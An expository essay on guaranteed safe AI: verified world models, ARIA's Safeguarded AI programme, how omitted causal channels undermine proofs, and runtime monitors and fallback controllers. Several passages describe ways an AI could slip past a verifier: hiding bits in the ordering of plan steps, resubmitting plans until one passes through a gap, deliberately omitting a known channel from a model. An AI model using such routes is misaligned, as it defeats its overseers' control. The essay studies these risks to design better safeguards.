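Keeping a probability for each theory helps if one of the theories includes temperature. Theories with and without temperature predict the cool-day records equally well, so those records give no reason to prefer either. A verifier that required the plan to be safe under both would block repairs in hot weather. If no theory on the list includes temperature, however, more data cannot correct the omission, because data only change the probabilities of the theories listed.

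### Tests on games

Researchers have tested AI-written world models mainly on games, where they can compare the model with the true rules. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) covers ten games, four of them invented for the study so that the language model could not have seen them. The researchers gave the language model the rules in English and recordings of random play, and it wrote a simulator in Python. Each recorded move became a test of whether the simulator produced the same next state, rewards and legal moves. The researchers sent any errors back to the language model until the simulator passed every test or the budget ran out. A conventional planning program then chose moves using the simulator. In nine of the ten games, the planning program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

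Five of the games involved hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. The language model usually wrote the simulator from recordings that showed all the cards. In a harder version, the recordings did not show them all, and the tests checked only whether the hidden events the program proposed would have produced what the player saw. The language model could still read in the rules which information was hidden.

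A system can pass a test on recorded play without knowing the rules. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares a program that a language model wrote from the rules with systems trained on recorded moves. One of these systems looked up the most similar of 10,000 recorded moves and copied the result. It reproduced all eight complete test runs exactly, but got only 30 per cent right on a set of questions chosen to cover every branch of the rules. A neural network trained on the same number of moves scored 50 per cent, and 0 when the researchers made the problem ten times larger. The program written from the rules scored 100 per cent on both. But the language model had the complete rules, which nobody has for a town or an economy.

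*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines the effect of leaving one rule out of a simulator. The rule was a tiebreak, added to a small board game, that can decide the winner by the remaining pieces. It decided 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A simulator without the tiebreak could pass the usual test with a perfect score, and it was right about at least 98 per cent of the positions that a planner considered. But a planner using this simulator scored only 40 per cent against an opponent that used the true rules, compared with 49.5 per cent when both used the true rules.

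If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N random games all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ.

If a rule matters in 2.5 per cent of games (r = 0.025), the chance that a sample never shows it is 60 per cent for 20 games and less than 1 per cent for 200. If the rule matters in one game out of 10,000, the chance is still 98 per cent for 200 games. More examples did not solve the problem. The language models, all from the GPT-5 family, did not work out the missing rule in any of the setups that Aguilar Martín tried, even from examples chosen to show it. He concluded that they were translating rules, not inferring them. This is one researcher's preprint about small games, and he found no such problem in games whose full rules the language model had.

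The simulator included both the pieces and the result, so the missing tiebreak is a missing arrow between them. Aguilar Martín also tested a case closer to a side channel, a version of noughts and crosses in which players could not see the whole board. He left this restriction out of the rules he gave the language model. The simulator predicted every move correctly but showed players the right view of the board only 2 per cent of the time. The test could not detect this error because it compared positions before and after a move, which do not record what each player sees. Noninterference proofs have the same weakness if their model leaves out the observer's clock.

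These tests can reveal a missing variable only indirectly. If the same recorded position and move sometimes lead to different results, no deterministic simulator can match them all, and its makers will notice that something is wrong. But this works only if the variable changes during the recordings and affects something they include. In an environment with real randomness, the variable's effect might look like noise.

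The tests on games also leave out the hardest step, deciding what to record, because the researchers do it themselves. *Mind-Studio* (2026) learns more from recordings than the systems above, picks out rare events because most moves repeat common ones, and tests candidate simulators on recordings it has held back. But it also starts from recordings that have already reduced each game to a list of symbols. High scores therefore show that AI can write accurate simulators in terms of known variables, a useful ability, but provide little evidence about whether it would notice that temperature was missing.

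### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system for real use. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, started in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple, its first director, planned three strands. Mathematicians would develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these languages. Other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

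In November 2025, shortly before applications were due, ARIA abandoned the second strand, which it had scheduled for 2026 and 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that in January 2026 he told The Guardian that the science of making advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

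ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy and transport, though existing projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the aim had been to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service. ARIA had thought companies might not make high-risk models openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director.

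The £18 million from the cancelled strand went to tools for modelling and proof, which ARIA had decided to expand while Dalrymple was still director. ARIA also made cybersecurity the first application, while power grids, supply chains and medical devices remain longer-term aims. In the revised plan, Ammann writes that an early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She also warns that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. AI might instead find a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the grid is stable and which is hard to find but much easier to check. The certificate would still apply to a model of the grid rather than to the grid itself.

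The mathematical work has continued. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed a Bristol project on world models among the active ones and marked several others as closed. The mathematical teams are supposed to define the new languages in a document about as long as a dissertation, and two other parts of the programme are supposed to write world models in those languages. But ARIA has cancelled one of those parts and narrowed the other to cybersecurity.

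The work on pharmaceutical supply chains comes closer to a model of an open environment. A team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. By mid-2026 the team was working with companies to build and test products, but ARIA's account of the project mentions no safety proof based on the models.

The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, from late 2026, invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks each verified system. ARIA had not yet announced who won funding in the previous round.

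Companies are also concentrating on computers. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, the programming-languages researcher Alcides Fonseca describes three recent efforts. Harmonic's AI agent fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. SF-Tensor is formalising PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's graphics processors. &Truth plans to verify software written by AI. For all this work, researchers can base the formal model on a programming language or a processor's documentation.

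## The argument that such models would omit causal channels

The missing temperature in the town's power model was an invented mistake, and anyone who noticed it could correct it. Critics of guaranteed safe AI have a more general worry. They expect every world model of an open environment to have gaps of this kind, and a capable AI to end up using them. Put together, their objections make an argument with five premises:

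1. Any usable model of an open environment leaves out some effects that really occur.
2. Some of these effects can carry serious harm.
3. A proof about the model cannot reveal them.
4. A system that searches hard for high-scoring plans is more likely than chance to pick one that works through an omitted effect.
5. As AI systems become more capable, the channels they can use grow faster than the modellers' list of channels.

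If all five premises are true, a gatekeeper that checks proofs against a world model becomes less reliable just as AI becomes dangerous enough to need one. Without the last premise, the argument still implies that the gatekeeper would let some harmful plans through, but not that the problem would get worse.

### Does every usable model leave something out?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that engineers have had formal verification for decades but have never produced a strong guarantee about a machine's effects in the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it to check that bugs would not cause a failure in the software of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof of the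 software would leave the other 80 per cent of the risk.

His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need to start from an accurate description of the body. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

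This example requires a stronger proof than the proposals do. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark only wanted the machine to refuse any sequence that was not on an approved list. A proof of that would concern the machine's electronics, not a human body. But a biosafety board would have to draw up the list, and the proof would not show whether the board had overlooked a danger. The buyer would also have to check that the machine matched the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes.

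A reader of Dickson's critique suggested a harder case that involves only software. A program sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet. Each request is harmless on its own, but the sequence triggers an undiscovered bug in the server's old version of MySQL, a widely used database program. To prove that the program can never do this, a verifier would need the code of every server the program might contact. A program that sends nothing would be easy to prove safe in this respect, but it would not be very useful.

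### Known physics and usable models

Omohundro answered that science already has a complete theory of everyday physics. He relies on an argument by the physicist Sean Carroll that the known particles and forces, together with general relativity, account for everything people ordinarily encounter. Except near black holes, the theory should hold at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers have built models of fluids, bearings and circuits on this physics, and Omohundro expects AI to translate them into the languages of proof assistants. For Rowhammer, he would have researchers model a memory chip down to its electromagnetic fields and materials and prove which access patterns flip bits. AI would then rewrite programs so that they never produce those patterns.

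He also points out that a proof need not simulate anything. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with displacement x and speed v. Its energy,

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

stays constant, so the displacement can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. No simulation could cover all future times like this. But the bound holds only if nothing else pushes the weight. If somebody bumps the table, the energy changes and the weight may swing further than the proof allows. The physics was right, but the model left out the person.

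Other participants replied that the known laws of physics do not provide usable models of everyday objects. One argued that somebody who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen an experiment with water could not work out how it freezes under high pressure. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, take many of their numbers from measurements, and build in large margins to cover effects they cannot model. A participant who had worked on molecular simulations objected that people at least know what each approximation leaves out. For example, people calculating water's freezing point ignore the gravity between molecules because they know it is far too weak to matter. He still said that he probably agreed with the sceptics about formal verification.

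The dispute about physics does not settle the database example, because the bug does not break any physical law. It depends on what somebody typed into a program, and a modeller could not learn that from a theory of particles. Omohundro's plan is more convincing for a memory chip, which has a fixed list of parts, though manufacturers would have to disclose the layout.

Nora Ammann, who now runs ARIA's programme, answered Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that no model represents the world perfectly, but says that a sound over-approximation is enough. Modellers can also often leave out the finest details. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the bat's soft rubber. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, though nobody had certified how large the error could be.

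Ammann's reply shows that an incomplete model can still be safe to use, so the critics must argue that some real behaviour that matters to the specification will fall outside what the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that over-approximate the relevant effects, but only "if feasible". Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that reality is "not just complicated; it's also partially unknown". A wide range for a quantity in the model can cover an unknown cause, but only if the cause acts through that quantity and keeps it within the range.

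A usable model need not have a harmful gap. Engineers might well make the power-line model safe by assuming a very low limit for the line. It is much harder to see how anyone could do the same for an AI that runs programs on the internet or writes to strangers.

### How much harm an omitted effect can carry

Most omitted effects do no harm, but a cause that is easy to leave out can be disastrous. Omohundro himself gave the example of a container ship that lost electrical power in Baltimore in March 2024, drifted out of its channel and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Six people died, the port was blocked for 11 weeks, and the estimated cost of a new bridge was $1.7 billion.

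Omohundro saw the accident as a case for provably safe design. Another participant asked how anyone could prove that a ship will not lose power for long enough to hit something. The proof would be trivial in a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, but hopelessly difficult in a model based on fundamental physics. Omohundro replied that engineers cannot prevent every physical failure but can bound the probability and limit the damage. Nobody had formally verified the ship or the bridge, so no proof failed, but a proof based on the circuit diagram would have left out the power loss that caused the disaster.

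The possible harm depends partly on what the AI can send through the gatekeeper. If it can only set 20 switches on or off, it has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible commands, and a computer could check every one of them in each state of the grid that the engineers consider. If it writes a 500-word message with just two reasonable choices for each word, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible messages. Their effects also depend on who reads them. Dickson notes that someone modeling whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people would not know whose minds to model, since the user might put the answer in an email, a social media post or a political speech.

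Ammann lists a related objection, that an AI could smuggle dangerous effects into a verified solution through steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. Suppose that a harmless plan has 20 steps and the specification allows them in any order. There are 20! possible orders, so the AI's choice among them can carry

log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits,

or about seven characters of text. Another AI that knew the code could read it. The proof that the plan is safe to carry out would be valid for every order, and a model that did not represent the reader would not show that anything had passed between the two systems. Seven characters are not many, but they could be a password, and an AI that submits plans every day could send a longer message in parts.

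### Why a successful proof gives no warning

Consider two possible worlds that agree on everything in the world model. In world W the plan is harmless, and in world W′ it does harm through an effect the model leaves out. The verifier uses only the model, so it finds the same proof in both. By Bayes' rule,

P(W′ | proof) / P(W | proof) = [P(W′) / P(W)] × [P(proof | W′) / P(proof | W)].

The last fraction is 1, so the proof does not change the odds of an omitted danger. It may still have made the plan safer overall by ruling out many dangers that the model does include.

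Building a proof can reveal omissions, however, because people have to write down exactly what they assume. Work on the time-protection proof, for example, uncovered a mistake that measurements had missed. In guaranteed safe AI, an AI would write much of the model and the proof, and a program would check the proof. People would then have fewer chances to notice omissions, unless they studied the model separately.

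Omohundro has also appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, which he takes to mean that a proof exists for any safety property a system really has. Under the theorem, a statement can be proved from a list of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. But the real world corresponds to at most one of these structures. If a system is safe in reality but unsafe in another structure that satisfies the same axioms, its safety can't be proved from them. If one of the axioms is false, such as the assumption that memory changes only when something writes to it, the real world is not one of these structures, and a proof of safety may exist for a system that is unsafe.

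### What a hard search does to the odds

So far the argument applies equally to a plan a cautious engineer wrote by hand. But an AI may compare thousands of plans before choosing one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the plans a verifier approves works through an omitted channel and does harm. An AI that picked an approved plan at random would cause harm 0.1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that the AI generates N approved plans independently and chooses the one with the highest score, for example the one that saves the most money. If the harmful plans always score higher than the others, the chosen plan is harmful whenever there is at least one harmful plan among the N. The probability of this is

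1 − 0.999ᴺ.

| Plans compared | Probability that the chosen plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100 | 9.5 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent |
| 5,000 | 99.3 per cent |

The verifier is equally good in every row. Only the amount of searching differs.

The assumption about scores does most of the work here. If harmful plans score no better than the rest on average, and are no more likely to get extreme scores, then even the best of 5,000 is harmful only 0.1 per cent of the time. In between, suppose that 1 in 100 harmless plans gets the top score and 1 in 10 harmful ones does. The share of harmful plans among those with the top score is

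(0.001 × 0.1) / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01.

An AI that searched until it had many top-scoring plans and took one of them would cause harm about 1 per cent of the time. That is ten times the rate for a plan picked at random, but further searching would not raise it.

If the AI calculates scores with the same world model that the verifier uses, an omitted effect cannot directly improve a plan's score, because the model does not contain it. The omission can still hide a harm. Suppose the town's operators never book repairs in July because they know line A can carry less power in the heat, and contractors charge less that month as a result. A world model without temperature includes the low price but not the reason for it. An AI searching for the cheapest date will choose a repair in July, and line A may overheat.

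The tiebreak that Aguilar Martín left out of his board game had a similar effect, because good play led to positions where the missing rule mattered far more often than random play did.

If an AI learns from the real results of its plans, effects that nobody modelled can also raise its score directly. An AI that was trying to do something forbidden could keep submitting plans until one passed. The verifier would reject plans that did harm through modelled channels, so any harmful plan that passed would have to use an omitted channel or exploit a mistake in the specification.

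However, an unplanned effect will often spoil a plan instead of improving it, and spoiled plans would score badly in real tests. The 63 per cent figure therefore follows from an unfavourable assumption and is not a forecast. Nobody knows how the scores of harmful and harmless plans would compare in a real application.

### Circuits that used unmodelled physics

Experiments with electronic circuits show that a search can exploit unmodelled effects without any intention to do so. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip that can be rewired by loading a string of bits. He wanted a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. This is difficult because each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat over much longer periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds.

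Thompson used a program to find the circuit instead of designing it himself. The program made 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each one into the chip and measured how differently the circuit responded to the two tones. It kept the best string, produced 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering the better strings, and repeated the test with the new set. The experiment took two to three weeks, with 5,000 rounds and roughly 250,000 measurements. After about 4,100 rounds the circuit seemed to work perfectly.

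To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether it still worked. He could fix all but 32. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed them. In one case it got much worse, although no other cell used the fixed cell's output. Thompson suspected that the cells were influencing one another through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. In a model of the chip as a set of logic gates, one could prove that these cells make no difference to the output.

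The circuit worked over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved but made mistakes outside it. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another 100 rounds of evolution produced a circuit that worked perfectly there.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a search that went further outside its intended boundaries. The goal was to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors. The search rewarded any strong output, even noise, because otherwise it never got started. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator at the right frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial.

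Other circuits in these experiments depended on the laboratory in unexpected ways. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier work, Layzell had found circuits that failed without the oscilloscope he used to observe them, because it provided a path to ground. When he added the oscilloscope to a simulation as a resistor, the simulated circuit worked too, so this effect was easy to model once he knew about it. A simulation of the oscillators included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected, but the simulated circuits still did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can contain only the interactions its programmer has specified, and programmers specify the ones they consider relevant.

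Both cases show that even a simple search program can find effects its designers had not considered. But both searches tested circuits on real hardware, so unmodelled effects could raise the score directly. An AI that planned entirely inside a simulation could not have discovered the radio signals. The circuits did no harm, and nobody had tried to prove anything about them. Their sensitivity to temperature and to a soldering iron suggests that plans that rely on such effects may often fail when conditions change.

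Thompson explained that human engineers seldom produce such circuits because they divide a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at each level of the design. The restrictions leave some of the hardware's abilities unused, but they let engineers predict what the whole system will do. If an AI designs equipment by search without similar restrictions, the equipment may be harder to model than what people build now.

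### Can the list of channels keep up?

A system with more parts has many more possible interactions. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, while 20 parts form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 such groups. A more capable AI can also do more with each part, for instance by finding software bugs or persuading people. But most of these combinations have no effect that matters, and modellers do not have to list each one. Berger and Naseredini covered every possible pattern of bit flips with a single assumption about how far from the accessed row the flips could occur. The number of possible interactions is therefore not enough to show that modellers will fall behind.

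One reply is that AI will also get better at modelling. Ammann expects it to help people build models faster and model more complicated systems, though she grants that there is room for disagreement about how much and how soon. Dickson thinks the help will come too late. He points out that human experts have already put enormous effort into modelling biology and physics, so AI systems at their level might not change much. He thinks only an AI well beyond human ability would, and people would need the protection before such an AI existed.

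A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that there are k harmful channels, and that modellers miss each one with probability m, independently of the others. They miss km channels on average, and the probability that they miss none is

(1 − m)ᵏ.

If an environment has 1,000 causal channels and modellers miss each one 0.1 per cent of the time, they miss one on average and have a 37 per cent chance of finding them all. If the number of channels doubles, that chance falls to about 14 per cent. If the miss rate also falls to 0.01 per cent, the chance rises to 82 per cent, so better modelling could more than make up for the extra channels. But nobody has measured the number of channels or the miss rate for any open environment, and it is hard to see how anyone could count the channels that everybody has missed.

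Progress so far has been uneven. In 2024 Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem suggests the forecast was about right. But modellers also have to notice missing axioms, which proving a theorem from given axioms doesn't require. The language models in Aguilar Martín's tests failed to infer even one missing rule of a small board game, though other models might do better.

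The AI that writes the world model and the AI that makes the plans may also have the same blind spots, particularly if they are the same system. This would make the planner less likely to use an omitted channel deliberately, but it could still use one unintentionally. Thompson's search used unmodelled effects even though it contained no information about electromagnetism. An untrustworthy modelling AI might deliberately omit a channel it knew about.

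AI agents escaped several test environments in 2026. As far as is publicly known, nobody had formally verified those environments, so the incidents are evidence about the agents' abilities but not about the reliability of proofs. Of the five premises, the claim that causal channels will grow beyond those the modellers listed has the least evidence.

### How far the hardware cases carry over

Computer chips ought to be far easier to model than a town, since people design every part of them and can test many copies. Yet Rowhammer and Spectre surprised the people who made and modelled the chips. By this comparison, a world model of a town should have more gaps than a model of a chip.

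But chips are also unusual in ways that make omissions more dangerous. Manufacturers pack memory cells so closely that the cells disturb one another, and keep much of the design secret. Confidentiality is also an unusually strict property. A leak of 25 bits a second can be enough to reveal a key, whereas an error of 0.1 megawatts makes no difference to a power line that is 10 megawatts below its limit. Several of the omitted effects were already known. Lampson had described timing channels in 1973, and Arm had warned in its manual about the behaviour that broke Prosper, but the modellers left these effects out to keep the proofs manageable.

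Bridges, which are exposed to wind, floods, rust and traffic, are a more encouraging comparison. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. They achieved this with generous margins and approximate, incomplete models of the surroundings. Omohundro also cites bridges in response to Dickson's claim that proofs about the physical world could at best cover rough approximations over short periods.

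One participant replied that the rules for building bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and look for a weakness the rules did not cover. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and gave this as a reason for wanting proofs.

Random memory errors rarely compromise an ordinary program's security, but in Govindavajhala and Appel's experiments, where they chose the program that was running, most errors were enough for an attack. Margins that work well against random disturbances such as weather may therefore offer much less protection against an AI that searches for the cases they do not cover.

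## Ways to guard against what a model leaves out

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI suggest several ways to guard against omitted channels. Modellers can allow for what they do not know. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens, operators can restrict what the AI does, and people can search for effects the model omits.

One example applies to all of these methods. A chemical plant heats ingredients in a vessel, cools the vessel with water, and must not let anything escape. An AI chooses the valve settings once a minute. The engineers' formal model covers the valves and the temperature. In the model, the vessel and its pipes stay intact up to 150 °C. The model leaves out vibration, but in the real plant the cooling pump shakes the pipes, badly at some speeds.

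### Vague but true

Nora Ammann's 2025 defence of incomplete models depends on the difference between being exact and being right. In her example, a model puts a temperature below 50 degrees without giving an exact value. If the temperature does stay below 50, the claim is true and a proof can use it. Logicians call a model sound if all its claims are true, and complete if every truth follows from it. A safety proof needs a sound model but not a complete one.

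Modellers usually express this vagueness as nondeterminism. The model allows several outcomes without giving their probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, considers this essential for machines that share the world with people, since nobody knows exactly when the car in front will brake.

In the plant, let T be the temperature now and f the number of degrees by which the valve settings should change it over the next minute, from −5 (full cooling) to 5. The engineers do not know exactly how warm the cooling water is or how pure the ingredients are, so they let unknown influences add any amount w between −1 and 1:

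new temperature = T + f + w.

To keep the temperature at or below 150 °C for every possible w, the AI has to choose f ≤ 149 − T. At 147 °C it may raise the temperature by at most 2 degrees, and at 150 °C it has to cool.

This proof covers some effects of vibration, even though the engineers never thought of it. For example, shaking might make a valve creep slightly. The theorem holds as long as all the unknown influences together add no more than 1 degree a minute, whatever causes them. Berger and Naseredini's Rowhammer theorem similarly allows any corruption within a fixed distance.

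But vibration might also jam the cooling valve, making the temperature rise 4 degrees a minute faster than it should, which the model rules out. Or it might slowly crack a weld, and the chemical would escape at 120 °C even though the temperature and valve settings were all within their permitted ranges.

The model is wrong about the weld, not just vague about it. A hybrid program is a model that combines computer steps with physical equations, and in Platzer's modelling language, "nothing changes unless the hybrid program indicates how". Leaving cracks out of the model therefore amounts to claiming that pipes never crack. The engineers can leave something open only if they include it in the model.

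### Ranges of probability

A nondeterministic model can be too cautious. Suppose it includes a failure of the cooling supply, after which the vessel would overheat and leak. If a proof had to cover every possibility, the plant could never run, because the supply could fail at any time. The engineers know that such failures are rare, but not exactly how rare.

Imprecise probability deals with this by using a set of probability distributions instead of one. The verifier judges each plan by the worst distribution in the set:

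P̄(leak) = the largest value of P(leak) for any distribution P in the set.

Suppose the specification permits a 1 per cent chance of a leak per month. The plan passes if the engineers use a single best guess of 0.5 per cent for the chance of a supply failure. If the plant's records are consistent with anything from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the worst case is 2 per cent, and the plan fails until the engineers install a second pump or collect enough data to narrow the range. Nondeterminism is the extreme case, in which the set contains every distribution over the listed outcomes.

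Ammann wants world models that can mix ordinary probabilities with this kind of ignorance. Ammann's programme pays mathematicians to develop languages for doing so. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still treats how to formally model more types of systems as an open question.

The result for vibration is much the same as before. Even if the shaking sometimes stops the pump, the guarantee holds as long as the true chance of a supply failure stays below 2 per cent. However, the range came from years in which people ran the pump at moderate speeds, and the AI might find a cheaper schedule that runs it at a speed that wrecks it. The guarantee still doesn't cover the cracked weld, because a distribution can only divide probability among events in the model.

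The engineers could add an event called "a leak for some other reason". If they modelled it with pure nondeterminism, no plan would pass. With imprecise probability, they could cap its chance at, say, 0.3 per cent a month, which would limit the guarantee to at most 99.7 per cent. They would have to base the cap on the accident records of similar plants run by people, which may be a poor guide to a plant run by an AI. Even so, this seems more honest than implicitly assuming that the chance of such a leak is zero.

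ARIA has also been willing to accept weaker guarantees than worst-case bounds. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) widened the planned research to include estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", if they involved adversarial training. Such an estimate gets closer to the probability that follows from the world model as computing time increases, but nobody can say how far off it is when the computer stops. For the weld, that probability is wrong, so the estimate would converge on the wrong answer.

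### What wide bounds cost

Engineers who worry about unknown causes can widen the bounds on w, but if they allow it to be as large as 6, the temperature could rise by 1 degree a minute even with full cooling. From 120 °C, a proof could then cover only the next 30 minutes, and the verifier would approve no day-long plan except leaving the plant switched off.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds expects most over-approximations of open environments to end up like this. He attended the workshop that produced the draft of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and could have been a co-author. Replying to Ammann, he called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and strong enough to be useful. Another critic asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology well enough to prove that an AI won't manipulate people.

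Ammann's best example is a test for whether a virus can infect humans. The test pairs each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells. She argues that showing no pair lets the virus in is enough to rule out infection, without simulating a body. The test is deliberately too strict, and would reject some useful gene therapies that need to enter cells. She admits that the wider defence system she sketches around it is beyond current abilities. The test also illustrates the problem of unlisted effects, since it would pass a virus that destroys wheat.

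Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. One is that the verifier can account for uncertainty about the model, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. For the weld, though, somebody would have to estimate the chance that the model is wrong, which is as hard as finding an upper bound on the chance of "a leak for some other reason".

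Another reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but different approaches rely on different beliefs. For example, a month's trial of the real plant would include vibration even if nobody had thought to model it.

They also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean the world is predictable enough to model. This argument has some force against the fear of an AI that plots to take over. But an AI might predict the world well with a neural network that nobody can turn into a formal model, and some failures, such as a cracked weld, don't require a plan.

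Omohundro's more practical answer to Hatfield-Dodds is that engineers can design systems to be simple enough to model, instead of modeling the world as they find it. Chip makers, for instance, follow design rules that keep circuits behaving as intended. The plant's builders could mount the pump on rubber and use flexible joints, which would make the claim that pipes do not crack closer to the truth. But they would have to know that vibration was a danger, or routinely isolate parts from one another.

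### Deriving a check from a proof

A runtime monitor compares observations with the model's predictions during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. Deciding what the monitor should check is hard. For example, an alarm that goes off at 150 °C is too late, because a physical system, unlike a computer program, cannot go back and try something else.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, obtain the check from the verified model itself. At each measurement they ask whether the model has at least one run that leads from the previous measurements to the new ones. In their logic this question is the formula

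⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺),

where α is one cycle of the model, x stands for the model's variables and x⁺ for their newly measured values. The angle brackets mean "for at least one run", whereas the safety proof is about every run. If the formula is true, what just happened is something the proof covers.

A computer could not evaluate this formula quickly enough during operation, because α contains differential equations and free choices. ModelPlex therefore uses a theorem prover beforehand to reduce it to ordinary arithmetic, and proves that whenever the arithmetic condition holds, the original formula does too. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a water tank that must not overflow. For the chemical plant, with T⁺ as the new temperature and t as the number of minutes since the last decision, the result would be

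−5 ≤ f ≤ 5, f ≤ 149 − T, 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 and |T⁺ − (T + f × t)| ≤ t.

The conditions on f check the AI's choice, the condition on t checks that decisions come often enough, and the condition on T⁺ checks the physics. These conditions are easy to get wrong when written by hand. For example, someone might wrongly require the stopwatch in the water-tank model to read zero because the model resets it in every cycle, but it has been running again by the time of the next measurement.

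ModelPlex generates three kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks each command and stops bad ones before they reach the valves. A model monitor checks whether the latest measurements fit the model. A prediction monitor checks whether the plant could become unsafe before the next decision if the physics differs from the model by up to a stated amount.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs down to the executable program and tried the system on commodity robots. Its safety depends on how accurately the model describes the physical surroundings, and the monitors check that accuracy during operation.

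### Handing control to a fallback

A monitor is only useful if the system responds sensibly to its alarms. A common arrangement is the simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes as a design for process-control systems. In a chemical plant, for example, an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, would normally run the plant. A simple, verified baseline controller is kept in reserve to shut off the ingredients and cool the vessel as fast as possible. A decision module switches to the baseline controller early enough for it to bring the plant back to safety.

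In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues removed the need to verify the baseline controller. At each step the following happens:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds further commands that should lead to a state in which the system can safely remain.
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the system.
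4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module goes on with the sequence it stored earlier.

The safety proof is by induction. The module starts with a safe sequence and only replaces it with another safe one, so it always has a safe sequence to follow. In one case study, neural networks steered simulated F-16 aircraft and caused a collision. With the decision module in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

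Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module could trivially achieve safety by rejecting every new command. They therefore also prove that the advanced controller stays in control as long as it behaves well and the other two components work as well as possible.

All of this assumes an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues do not think this overly burdensome, since ordinary control theory assumes the same, but the assumption is a serious limitation when the model omits an effect. In the chemical plant, the fallback runs the cooling pump at full speed, which may be the speed at which the pipes shake most. An unrelated alarm could then trigger the fallback and cause the leak.

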